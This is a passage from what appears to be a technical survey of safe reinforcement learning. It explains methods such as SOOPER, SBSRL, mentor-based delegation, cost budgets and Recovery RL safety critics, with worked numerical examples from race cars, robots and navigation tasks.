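The second half of the last assumption is stronger than it looks, because a cautious driver who incurs less cost than a racing driver on a normal lap may not do so when taking over halfway through a fast corner. This half affects how much the agent can learn, but not its safety.

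SOOPER also needs a calibrated model throughout learning, and someone or something to reset the system after each episode.

### When the prior policy takes over

SOOPER keeps a running total of the discounted cost in the current episode. Before each action, it predicts the further cost if the agent takes this action and the prior policy then finishes the episode. The agent may act if

$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic future cost} < d$

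Otherwise the prior policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the predicted discounted future cost is 3.5. Without an uncertainty penalty, the total would be 9.5 and the agent could continue. But the model has little data from this part of the track, so a penalty of 1 raises the total to 10.5 and the prior policy takes over. If more data later reduce the penalty to 0.3, the same situation gives a total of 9.8 and the agent may continue. SOOPER never lists the safe policies, but more of them pass the check as the penalty shrinks.

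The safety proof resembles the one for a backup controller. Whenever the agent acts, the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget on average, so the agent always has an acceptable fallback. This fallback does not have to end in an invariant set. The agent may also visit states that the prior policy would avoid, if enough budget remains.

Ideally the prediction would use the worst model in the set, but finding that model is intractable. SOOPER instead predicts with the central model and adds $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty at every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst case if

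$\lambda = \bar C\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\dfrac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ the width factor of the error band, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\bar C$ the larger of two limits, on the cost per step and on the kernel.

This factor can be very large. It is 5,940 when $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step then adds about 6 to the predicted cost, more than half the budget in the example. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was a tuning parameter. On a cart-pole task, raising it made the agent more reliably safe but reduced its reward.

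### Learning to need the prior policy less

Between real episodes, the agent practises in its learned model. It can try anything there, but a simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would have switched to the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the lowest total reward the prior policy would get from that point under any model in the set.

If this final reward is 20 and another route would safely earn 35 from the same point, the agent learns to take the other route. If it cannot find a better route, it loses nothing by letting the prior policy take over. In earlier methods that ended episodes this way, the designer had to choose the final reward.

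Ending the episode also replaces the safety constraint during practice, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the agent. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and race car tasks.

The agent earns a bonus as well for visiting states where the model is uncertain. ActSafe explores first and pursues reward later, whereas SOOPER does both from the first episode. This makes it possible to prove something about its performance during learning. Over $N$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret is at most of order

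$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$

and every episode's policy meets the budget. The regret here is measured against the best safe policy, and $\Gamma$ is the most that the data could have taught the model by then.

If $\Gamma$ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would lead to only 10 times the regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. It does for very smooth kernels, where $\Gamma$ grows like a power of $\log N$, but it may not for rougher ones.

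Two of the theorem's conditions reconcile it with the example of the delivery robot that could never safely test the third corridor. First, the theorem defines safety as a limit on expected cost, so an agent may take a risky action if it does so rarely enough. Second, the proof uses a prior policy that adds Gaussian randomness to its actions, so it occasionally tries every possible action.

This second condition makes the bound very weak for a prior policy with little randomness. Suppose each action is a single number between −1 and 1. If the policy's randomness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the proof multiplies part of the regret by at least about 1,800. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is more than $10^{85}$. The theorem shows that the agent eventually approaches the best safe policy, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how long that takes.

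### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train prior policies for five tasks on simulators with the wrong physics, then continued learning on simulators with the right physics. In some tasks, the training simulator had different motor strengths, friction or limb lengths. In the race car task, it left out the forces between tyres and ground, the kind of structural error that SPiDR's disagreement penalty could miss. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it earned about as much as the best of the other methods that stayed within the budget, or more.

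They also tested several other starting points:

- On a cart-pole task, the agent saw only three small greyscale images at a time. It met the constraint and came close to the best possible performance.
- On a navigation task, the prior policy came from 2 million stored transitions (a transition is a record of one state, one action and the state that followed). SOOPER improved on it, stayed safe and beat the other methods.
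- On a harder navigation task, three prior policies with different levels of caution all led to safe learning and similar final performance.
- Random disturbances of up to 0.25, on actions that range from −1 to 1, did not cause violations, although the prior policies had trained without them.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car, which SOOPER steered 60 times a second towards a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs with different random seeds, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the prior policy.

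SOOPER's experiments do not match its theory exactly. The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ, but nobody has proved that such an ensemble is calibrated. The practical version also learns the reward and the cost from data, whereas the main proofs assume both are known. Wendl and colleagues sketch how to extend the proofs to this case.

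### A sample of models instead of the worst one

SOOPER's uncertainty penalty can make it more cautious than necessary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes SBSRL, which has no such penalty. SBSRL draws a finite number of models at random and accepts a policy only if it is safe, with a margin, on all of them. The policy with costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 would fail this test because of the fifth car, whereas plain domain randomisation would accept it.

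If SBSRL draws enough models, at least one will probably be close to the true system everywhere. A policy that is safe on all the sampled models is safe on that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference $\zeta$ between that model and the true system. After each episode, wherever a sampled model's prediction lies outside the new error band, SBSRL moves the prediction to the nearest edge of the band.

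To encourage exploration, SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty, and the designer has to choose its size. SBSRL instead requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the agent follows it.

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. SBSRL also stops after finitely many episodes with a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could reach through a continuous chain of safe policies, each with an expected cost at least a little below the budget. Halving $\epsilon$ takes roughly four times as many episodes.

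The difficulty is how many models count as enough. The required margin is

$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\dfrac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}$

for episodes of $T$ steps with a cost of at most $C_{\max}$ per step. With 100 steps, a cost of at most 1, four state variables and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires $\zeta$ to be 0.000005. Suppose the initial uncertainty has a width of 1 for each variable and the RKHS norm bound is 2. At a failure probability of 5%, the paper's formula then requires more than $10^{25}$ sampled models.

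*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL) acknowledges that its theorem's bound on the number of models can be large, but reports that far fewer are enough in practice. In the Gaussian process experiments, SBSRL used 30 models and kept a simulated pendulum and cart-pole within their limits, while a version that checked only the average model violated the constraint on both. The result supports testing policies on several models, but the theorem does not explain why 30 should be enough.

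SBSRL also learned on a real race car at 60 Hz, with an ensemble of five neural networks. The agent began with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy and learned for 75 episodes, with three random seeds. It earned more reward than the prior policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs. According to the paper, its theorems do not apply to the neural network version.

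### What a limit on average cost allows

On both race cars, the cost of hitting a tyre was the kinetic energy of the collision. SBSRL's budget of 15 was chosen to allow light contact, so "safe throughout learning" means that the average cost stayed below a limit, even if the car sometimes touched something.

For toy cars and tyres this is sensible, but a policy with a low average cost can still cause rare disasters. If a serious crash has a cost of 100 and an ordinary episode has a cost of zero, a policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty has an expected cost of 5, well within a budget of 10. The theorems guarantee with high probability only that the expected cost is within the budget, so the cost of a single episode can still be far higher.

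SOOPER's discounting adds to the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a crash at the start. (The experiments measured undiscounted costs, so their results do not have this flaw.)

Wendl and colleagues chose this definition because it can cover several other notions of safety. For instance, a designer can set the cost to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and end the episode after a crash. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a crash, and a budget of 0.01 limits it to 1% per episode. That may still be too high, because the chance of at least one crash over 100 independent episodes could reach 63%. A much smaller budget would reduce this risk, but the prior policy must also meet that budget under every model in the set.

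Both papers list guarantees for individual states as future work. Until these exist, a backup controller that checks every step is the better choice where a single violation would be unacceptable.

### When the prior policy is worse than assumed

The designer has to choose how wide to make the model set. A wide set probably contains the real system, but there may be no policy that is safe under every model in it. Narrowing the set makes it easier to find a policy, but that policy may be unsafe on the real system. When no policy qualifies, As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely online. Safe online learning is of limited use here because it needs a safe starting point of its own.

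Wendl and colleagues analyse one shortcoming of the prior policy, which is that it can meet the budget but still have a higher future cost from some states than the best safe policy. For example, suppose the agent has used 6 of its budget of 10 when it reaches a fast corner. The best safe policy would get through the corner and finish at a further cost of 3, for a total of 9. But the rule uses the prior policy's further cost of 5, which gives a total of 11, so it stops the agent from entering the corner at that speed.

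The agent remains safe, but it never learns the best policy, however much data it collects or however well it knows the dynamics. It approaches only the best of the policies from which the prior policy could always take over within the budget. A weak backup controller imposes the same limit. On Hopper, an agent whose prior policy could hop slowly would be able to learn a much wider range of policies than one whose prior policy could only stand still.

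The outcome is worse if the real system lies outside the model set and the prior policy exceeds the budget. If that policy's real expected cost is 12, switching to it at the first step leads to an expected cost of 12. The analysis does not cover this case. The tests with three levels of caution don't cover it either, because all three prior policies were cautious enough for the gap they faced. Safety therefore depends on the bound on the gap, and whether anyone can test such a bound is a separate problem.

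### Where the stored data come from

A stored dataset of two million transitions, recorded at 60 steps a second, took more than nine hours of continuous driving to collect, and somebody had to keep the car safe during that time.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replies that its theory does not depend on where the prior knowledge comes from, so a simulator would also work if the designer can bound its error. The paper also argues that needing prior knowledge is not a particular fault of its approach, because safe exploration makes no sense without any. Both points are fair, but the data still have to be collected with some policy, whether safe or unsafe.

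If the data came from a safe policy, the designer already had one, and the recordings contain little about what happens near the limits. A policy trained on them will therefore keep well away from those limits. If the data came from an unsafe policy, the recordings are more informative, but the violations have already happened. In the paper's simulated benchmarks, the stored data could come from a potentially unsafe policy, while the data for the real car came from a safe one.

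Wendl and colleagues also trained a prior policy for their real car from stored data. They needed only 25,000 transitions, which they estimate is about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on the prior policy without exceeding the budget. But the policy they had trained in simulation drove the car while these data were collected, so the dataset could not have replaced the simulator. A company that already runs a fleet of similar cars could use its ordinary driving records. For the first car of a new kind, someone has to drive it by hand or build a simulator good enough to train a safe first policy.

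## Asking a mentor when the agent does not know what is safe

Someone who can manually drive the first car of a new kind can also ride along and help the agent when it is unsure. On this view, the designer does not have to gather all the knowledge about what is safe in advance, because the agent can ask for it when needed.

Kosoy (2019) argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that if a person can do a task, the necessary prior knowledge already exists, and the challenge is to transfer it to the agent. Much of this knowledge is complex, partly intuitive and hard to write down as a formal specification. For example, a driver can brake correctly before a bend without being able to list the safe speed for every bend.

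Asking also saves work, since the mentor only has to handle situations that arise. And if a caretaker sends the delivery robot down the third corridor, the robot learns that the floor is strong enough.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy starts from a choice like the one facing the cart whose motor may be wired backwards. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which is which. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and disregarding earlier mistakes. Neither approach is acceptable for surgery or an expensive spacecraft.

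Kosoy's agent can instead delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state has at least a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking the best long-term action.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. If the hypothesis it picked is true, the advisor takes the agent's intended action with probability at least $\epsilon$. Seeing the advisor take that action rules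 out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it.

An advisor who chooses at random among the safe actions is therefore good enough, and the agent will eventually do much better than this advisor. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold, and the bound on average regret falls to a tenth. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses $N$, roughly as $N^{1.5}$, and the proof requires a finite number of states.

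### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world-models and does not require the designer to define what counts as a disaster. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 99%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

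Such an agent avoids anything new, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to ask, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get under those models. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random amount, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero.

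Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a reactor overheating. The proof imagines a "doom model" that is identical to the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can count against this model. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep it, any policy that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or the mentor acts. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

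$\dfrac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the doom model's probability as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 1/1,000, keeping this risk below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise $w$ to nearly 1. A $\beta$ of 0.99999 would then be enough.

The theorem holds even for disasters that nobody can describe, as long as a computer could detect them within the limits set for the models. However, the agent's calculations are intractable, and the results on reward and on asking the mentor hold only in the limit of infinite time.

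In Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* (2026), the mentor takes over when the best return the agent expects falls below a threshold. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) later examines what happens to this rule when a learned predictor replaces the ideal calculation. Suppose returns range from $-L$ to 1, the predictor's probabilities are off by at most $b$, and the planner underestimates the best return by at most $\zeta$. The approximate agent then makes the same decision as the ideal one whenever the ideal value is more than $(L+1)b + \zeta$ from the threshold. With $L = 9$, $b = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.15. Closer to the threshold, the approximate agent may fail to hand over to the mentor when it should.

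### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent observes an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. This approach does not use probabilities over world-models.

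Suppose an agent's payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds. Its average payoff is almost perfect, but the product of its payoffs is only 0.37. The agent would count as a success in ordinary online learning, where performance is measured by average or total payoff.

The regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

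To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the agent needs some connection between them. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$

Here $\mu$ is the payoff and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$. If the agent responds to $x$ with the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$, the chance of survival changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

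### Why a few questions are not enough

This assumption is not enough by itself. If an agent asks the mentor in a vanishing fraction of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows (Theorem 4.1). This means that on some problems the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action causes no loss at the edges of the section and a loss of at most $L/2f$ in the middle, where $f$ is the number of sections. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses can be independent without violating local generalization, so the agent learns nothing about the next section by asking the mentor in this one.

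Suppose $T$ is a million, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 99% of them, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that step by 0.000025 on average, and about half a million of them reduce the overall chance of survival to roughly four in a million.

With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them, but with as many sections as rounds, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would keep a fair chance of survival. The proof therefore uses a number in between, about $\sqrt{QT}$ for $Q$ questions.

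### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor in this proof follows 10,000 unrelated rules, which no learner could guess from a few examples. Real mentors are usually more predictable. For example, a doctor might refer every patient whose scan shows a spot above a certain size, and then the agent only has to learn that size.

Theorem 5.2 covers mentors whose policy comes from a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions for this. The first is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make when it is told the right answer after every round. The second is finite VC dimension, a weaker condition that is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated in one place. Under either condition, both the regret and the fraction of rounds in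 which the agent asks a question can approach zero.

The algorithm combines two parts:

- A standard method called Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight. The agent asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
- Before acting, the agent looks for a similar input for which the mentor chose this same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.

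Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the second part limits the loss from each one. Any wrong action was the mentor's choice for a nearby input, so by local generalization the loss is at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. As $T$ grows, the permitted distance shrinks fast enough for the total loss to approach zero.

Learnability alone is not enough either. Suppose the mentor acts differently only in one short, unknown interval, and a single mismatch with the mentor is fatal. The class of such mentor policies is easy to learn, but an agent that rarely asks will probably never ask in that interval. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret again approaches 1.

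### Irreversible steps without resets

The 2024 model measures regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who faces the same inputs. If an early mistake takes the agent to a place where even the mentor could do nothing, the agent has no further regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, fix this by comparing separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same start. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor avoids, all the reward it later loses counts as regret. The setting has no resets and allows infinitely many states.

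The proof starts from ordinary online learning and reaches this problem through three reductions. Suppose a run has a million time steps, the state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, $L$ is 0.1, and the mentor's policy class has Littlestone dimension 5.

1. A learner that sees the mentor's action after every step makes at most 5 mistakes. The new algorithm shows it the answer at only about 32,000 randomly chosen steps. This multiplies the bound on expected mistakes by about 32, to roughly 160.
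2. The agent follows this learner in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. With the paper's threshold of 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the agent's chance of a catastrophe is at most about 1.6 percentage points higher than the mentor's.
3. The same algorithm also earns a high reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the similarity assumption too, the expected loss relative to the mentor is at most about 16,000 over the million steps.

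The third step works because the agent never sees the payoffs and so behaves the same whatever they measure. The guarantee from the second step therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including ones that measure how far the agent's next state is likely to depart from the mentor's. An agent that does well on all of these spends its time in much the same states as the mentor and earns a similar reward. This requires similarity to apply to the dynamics as well, so that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

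The number of questions rises steeply with the number of state variables, because the agent has to ask in every region it visits. The table shows how the bound changes, leaving out constant factors.

| State variables | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It suggests that stored data could replace many of the questions.

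### Doing nothing when nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a mentor may be unavailable, too expensive or available only later. They classify earlier methods by what they assume in order to cope with possibly disastrous actions:

- Most methods assume that every error is recoverable, because losses are bounded, someone resets the system, or the agent can get back from any state.
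- Some give the agent full knowledge of the safety constraint.
- Others give it a safe fallback action and let it learn the constraint.
- Others let it ask for help.

Methods with a fallback usually also assume that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin and that the worst possible violation is bounded. Suppose the budget for the expected cost is 1, the fallback costs 0.6 and the worst action costs 10. The agent can then try any action with a probability of about 4% and still meet the budget. If the worst cost had no limit, this probability would have to be zero.

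Liaw and Plaut drop both assumptions. In each round, their agent either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work for one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

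Caution is provably necessary but not always sufficient. An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if inputs very far from the familiar one are common enough. If all inputs are very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

The algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar input. It divides the region into small bins and commits in each bin until the results show that committing there is harmful. A shield, by contrast, blocks an action unless there is evidence that it is safe.

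The trusted region has a radius of $\ln T$, or about 14 for a million rounds. If $L$ is 1, the agent can lose about 14 from a single mistake there, which is 14 times the largest possible gain but small compared with what it could earn over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that whether an error counts as irreparable in their model depends on the length of the run. This definition does not fit a loss that would be unacceptable however long the run, such as a death.

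For fixed input distributions, the average regret approaches zero, but slowly. With one input variable, $L = 1$ and little noise, the main term of the bound, ignoring constants, is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million.

The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. A program that reads scans can decline to give a diagnosis, but the cart at 0.9 drifts off its rail if the agent does nothing, and a car that stops responding on a motorway is dangerous.

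### The mentor is also a backup policy

An agent that asks at every step follows the mentor, so a designer who supplies a safe mentor has already supplied a safe policy. These methods avoid the lower bound for agents stuck in their initial safe set because asking is always safe and can provide information about actions outside that set.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving the run, so does an agent with zero regret. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is reasonable advice, but in giving it they concede that asking for help cannot make an application safe if nobody knows how to do it safely.

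A mentor is still easier to supply than a verified backup controller in that nobody has to write down the mentor's policy or prove in advance where it works. Mentors in these methods also choose actions, which people are fairly good at, instead of judging the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter give their mentor this role because, they warn, a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the supervisor would never carry out.

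### Similarity is another smoothness assumption

Local generalization is similar to the assumption that lets a rover certify that the next cell is safe. If the payoff is Lipschitz continuous and the mentor always chooses the safest action, local generalization holds with a constant twice the Lipschitz constant.

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption in their 2025 paper by arguing that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the scans would place the two scans far apart. The agent needs only a measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, and doesn't have to know $L$ or construct this description.

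That is less than SafeMDP needs, but still a lot. The proof requires exact distances. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and acknowledges that building one is a major open problem. A detector that treated the two spots as similar when their risks differed would stop the agent from asking when it should. The algorithm can run without $L$, but nobody can work out how safe a run of a given length will be without it.

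Cohen and Hutter's method does not need a measure of distance, but their agent has to include the true world among its models and carry out an intractable calculation. Kosoy's agent also has to include the true world among its models, and it can have only a few of them.

### When the answer comes too late

In all these models, the environment pauses while the agent asks for help. A car at 100 km/h covers about 56 metres if the mentor takes two seconds to respond, and then needs another 48 metres to stop on a dry road. The agent would have to recognise that it needs help more than 100 metres before the wall.

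The agent can also ask far too many questions for a person to keep up with. At 60 decisions a second, the rate of the race cars in the previous section, a million steps take about four and a half hours. The 32,000 questions in the worked example would then arrive at about two per second.

The mentor could instead be a program, since Cohen and Hutter allow any policy known to be safe. But a program that gives a safe action in every state the agent might reach is a backup controller, and the designer still has to obtain one.

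Liaw and Plaut recognise that an agent may have to keep itself safe until help arrives, and they propose abstention. Abstention suits decisions that can be postponed, such as reading a scan, where a hospital can set difficult cases aside for a doctor. A fast machine would need a backup controller as well as a mentor, to keep it safe while it waited, for example by braking.

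## Accepting some failures during learning

Hitting a wall while waiting for a mentor's answer is a serious accident for a car, but many failures are easy to fix. Suppose a robot arm is learning to stack empty boxes, and someone needs two minutes to rebuild a stack that the arm knocks over. Rebuilding after two hundred collapses would take less than seven hours. Engineers might need weeks to verify a backup controller for the arm, or to find a defensible limit on how abruptly a stack can become unstable. When failures are this easy to fix, some researchers would rather let the agent fail and learn from it.

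The case for accepting some failures is strongest when the prior knowledge is doubtful. A safety proof that rests on a wrong constant does not prevent failures, and it may leave the designer unprepared for them. A collapse, however, provides evidence about the real arm and boxes. Methods that use a lot of prior knowledge have also had failures, such as the early violations under Goodall's shield.

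*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) points out that when an agent sees only images, the dynamics and constraints often cannot be specified exactly in advance. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) goes further and argues that an agent probably cannot learn complex skills without ever failing, since even people and animals fail regularly.

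### Budgets instead of a ban

Methods that accept some failures replace the ban on violations with a budget, which can limit total violations over a run or average violations per episode. SOOPER also has a budget for average cost, but its prior policy is supposed to keep it within that budget from the first episode. Without such a policy, the agent has to learn to stay within the budget.

The usual method puts a price $\lambda$ on cost. If the budget is $d$, the agent maximises

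$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - d)$

and the program raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. With a budget of 5, an average cost of 8 and a price of 2, the agent loses 6 points. If the price starts too low, it rises only because the agent keeps overspending, so early violations are part of how the method works.

*CSPO* (2026) tries to shorten this phase. It argues that a uniform penalty can make a policy overshoot and swing back and forth where the cost changes steeply near the limit. Its correction accounts for this steepness and applies only after a violation. The paper also measures how quickly the policy returns to safety and how often violations occur throughout training, whereas many comparisons report only the finished policy.

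### Trying actions that might be safe

Sridharan and Yoo show that a budget on total violation allows a simpler algorithm with more actions to choose from. Their algorithm for keeping every round safe may choose only from the pessimistic set. With a budget, the simpler algorithm chooses from the optimistic set, which contains every action that is safe under at least one remaining model.

Suppose the agent tries such an action and the true constraint value is 0.4, above the limit of zero. At least one remaining model predicted a value of zero or less. The true function is very probably among the remaining models, so the models disagreed about this action by at least 0.4. A large violation can therefore occur only where the models disagree a lot, which is also where a measurement is most informative.

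Lemma 4.4 turns this into a limit on the total. With high probability, for any positive $\alpha$,

$\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^*(a_t) \le \alpha T + \frac{20\,R\,E(\alpha)}{\alpha}$

where $R$ limits the total squared error of the agent's predictions and $E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension. For a linear constraint in $d$ dimensions, the best choice of $\alpha$ gives a total of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

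Safe rounds add negative terms to this sum, so they could in principle cancel out some violations. The proof rules this out because it bounds each violation separately, using the disagreement between models.

The algorithm accepts an initial safe set but uses it only to discard models, so the set may be empty. In the example where only the zero action was known to be safe, an agent that had to be safe in every round could only repeat that action forever. Here the agent can try other directions and soon learn the constraint. The lemma also limits the agent's regret to that of the underlying learning algorithm, with no extra term for safety.

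The lemma assumes that the agent survives its mistakes and that the next round always begins as usual. Constraint values lie between −1 and 1, so no violation counts for more than 1. A limit on the total violation also treats one violation of 1 the same as a hundred violations of 0.01.

### Predicting the next failure

In reinforcement learning, an agent can use its failures to predict new ones. A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely a violation is if the agent takes a given action and then follows its current policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues train theirs to satisfy

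$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$

where $c$ is 1 if state $s$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant violations count for less.

In one of their navigation tasks, $\gamma$ was 0.8 and the agent had to keep $Q$ at or below 0.3. If a collision is certain in six steps, a perfect critic gives 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the agent may carry on. At five steps the estimate is 0.33, which is too high. If the chance of a collision is only 50%, the estimate first exceeds 0.3 two steps before the possible collision.

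When the estimate is too high, a recovery policy takes over. It has learned to choose actions that lower the critic's estimate, and it returns control once the task policy proposes an acceptable action. This is a shield whose check and backup policy are both learned. It can work directly from camera images, but nobody has verified either part.

The task policy also has to learn the results of its own proposals. If it proposes driving forwards and the recovery policy turns left instead, the program records the result under "forwards". Without this relabelling, the task policy can keep proposing the same unsafe action, and in one test it rarely completed the task.

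### Violations before and during learning

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this earlier method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They first gave the agent stored data that included violations. The table's last column shows how many violations during later learning happened after the recovery policy had taken over.

| Task | Stored transitions | Stored transitions with a violation | Later violations under the recovery policy |
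|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 8,000 | 455 | – |
| Second navigation task | 8,000 | 778 | – |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 86% |
| Lifting a block from among others | 20,000 | 363 | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

(The simulated percentages are for a recovery policy that plans with a learned model. The two navigation tasks had almost no later violations.)

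The Recovery RL paper compared methods by dividing the number of successes plus 1 by the number of violations plus 1. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. The measure suits people who can accept failures, because an agent with 999 successes and 99 violations scores 10, the same as one with 9 successes and no violations.

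In the same paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a human supervisor instead. Judging by the last column, this might help with the block task, where the critic's estimate had nearly always crossed the threshold before a violation. It would not have prevented any of the violations on the surgical robot, because the estimate was still below the threshold each time. The robot results come from only three runs, but they are the only ones from real hardware.

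### A critic that errs on the side of danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues address this weakness by making the critic overestimate danger. Training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore probably overestimates the risk of actions that the agent would choose but has rarely tried.

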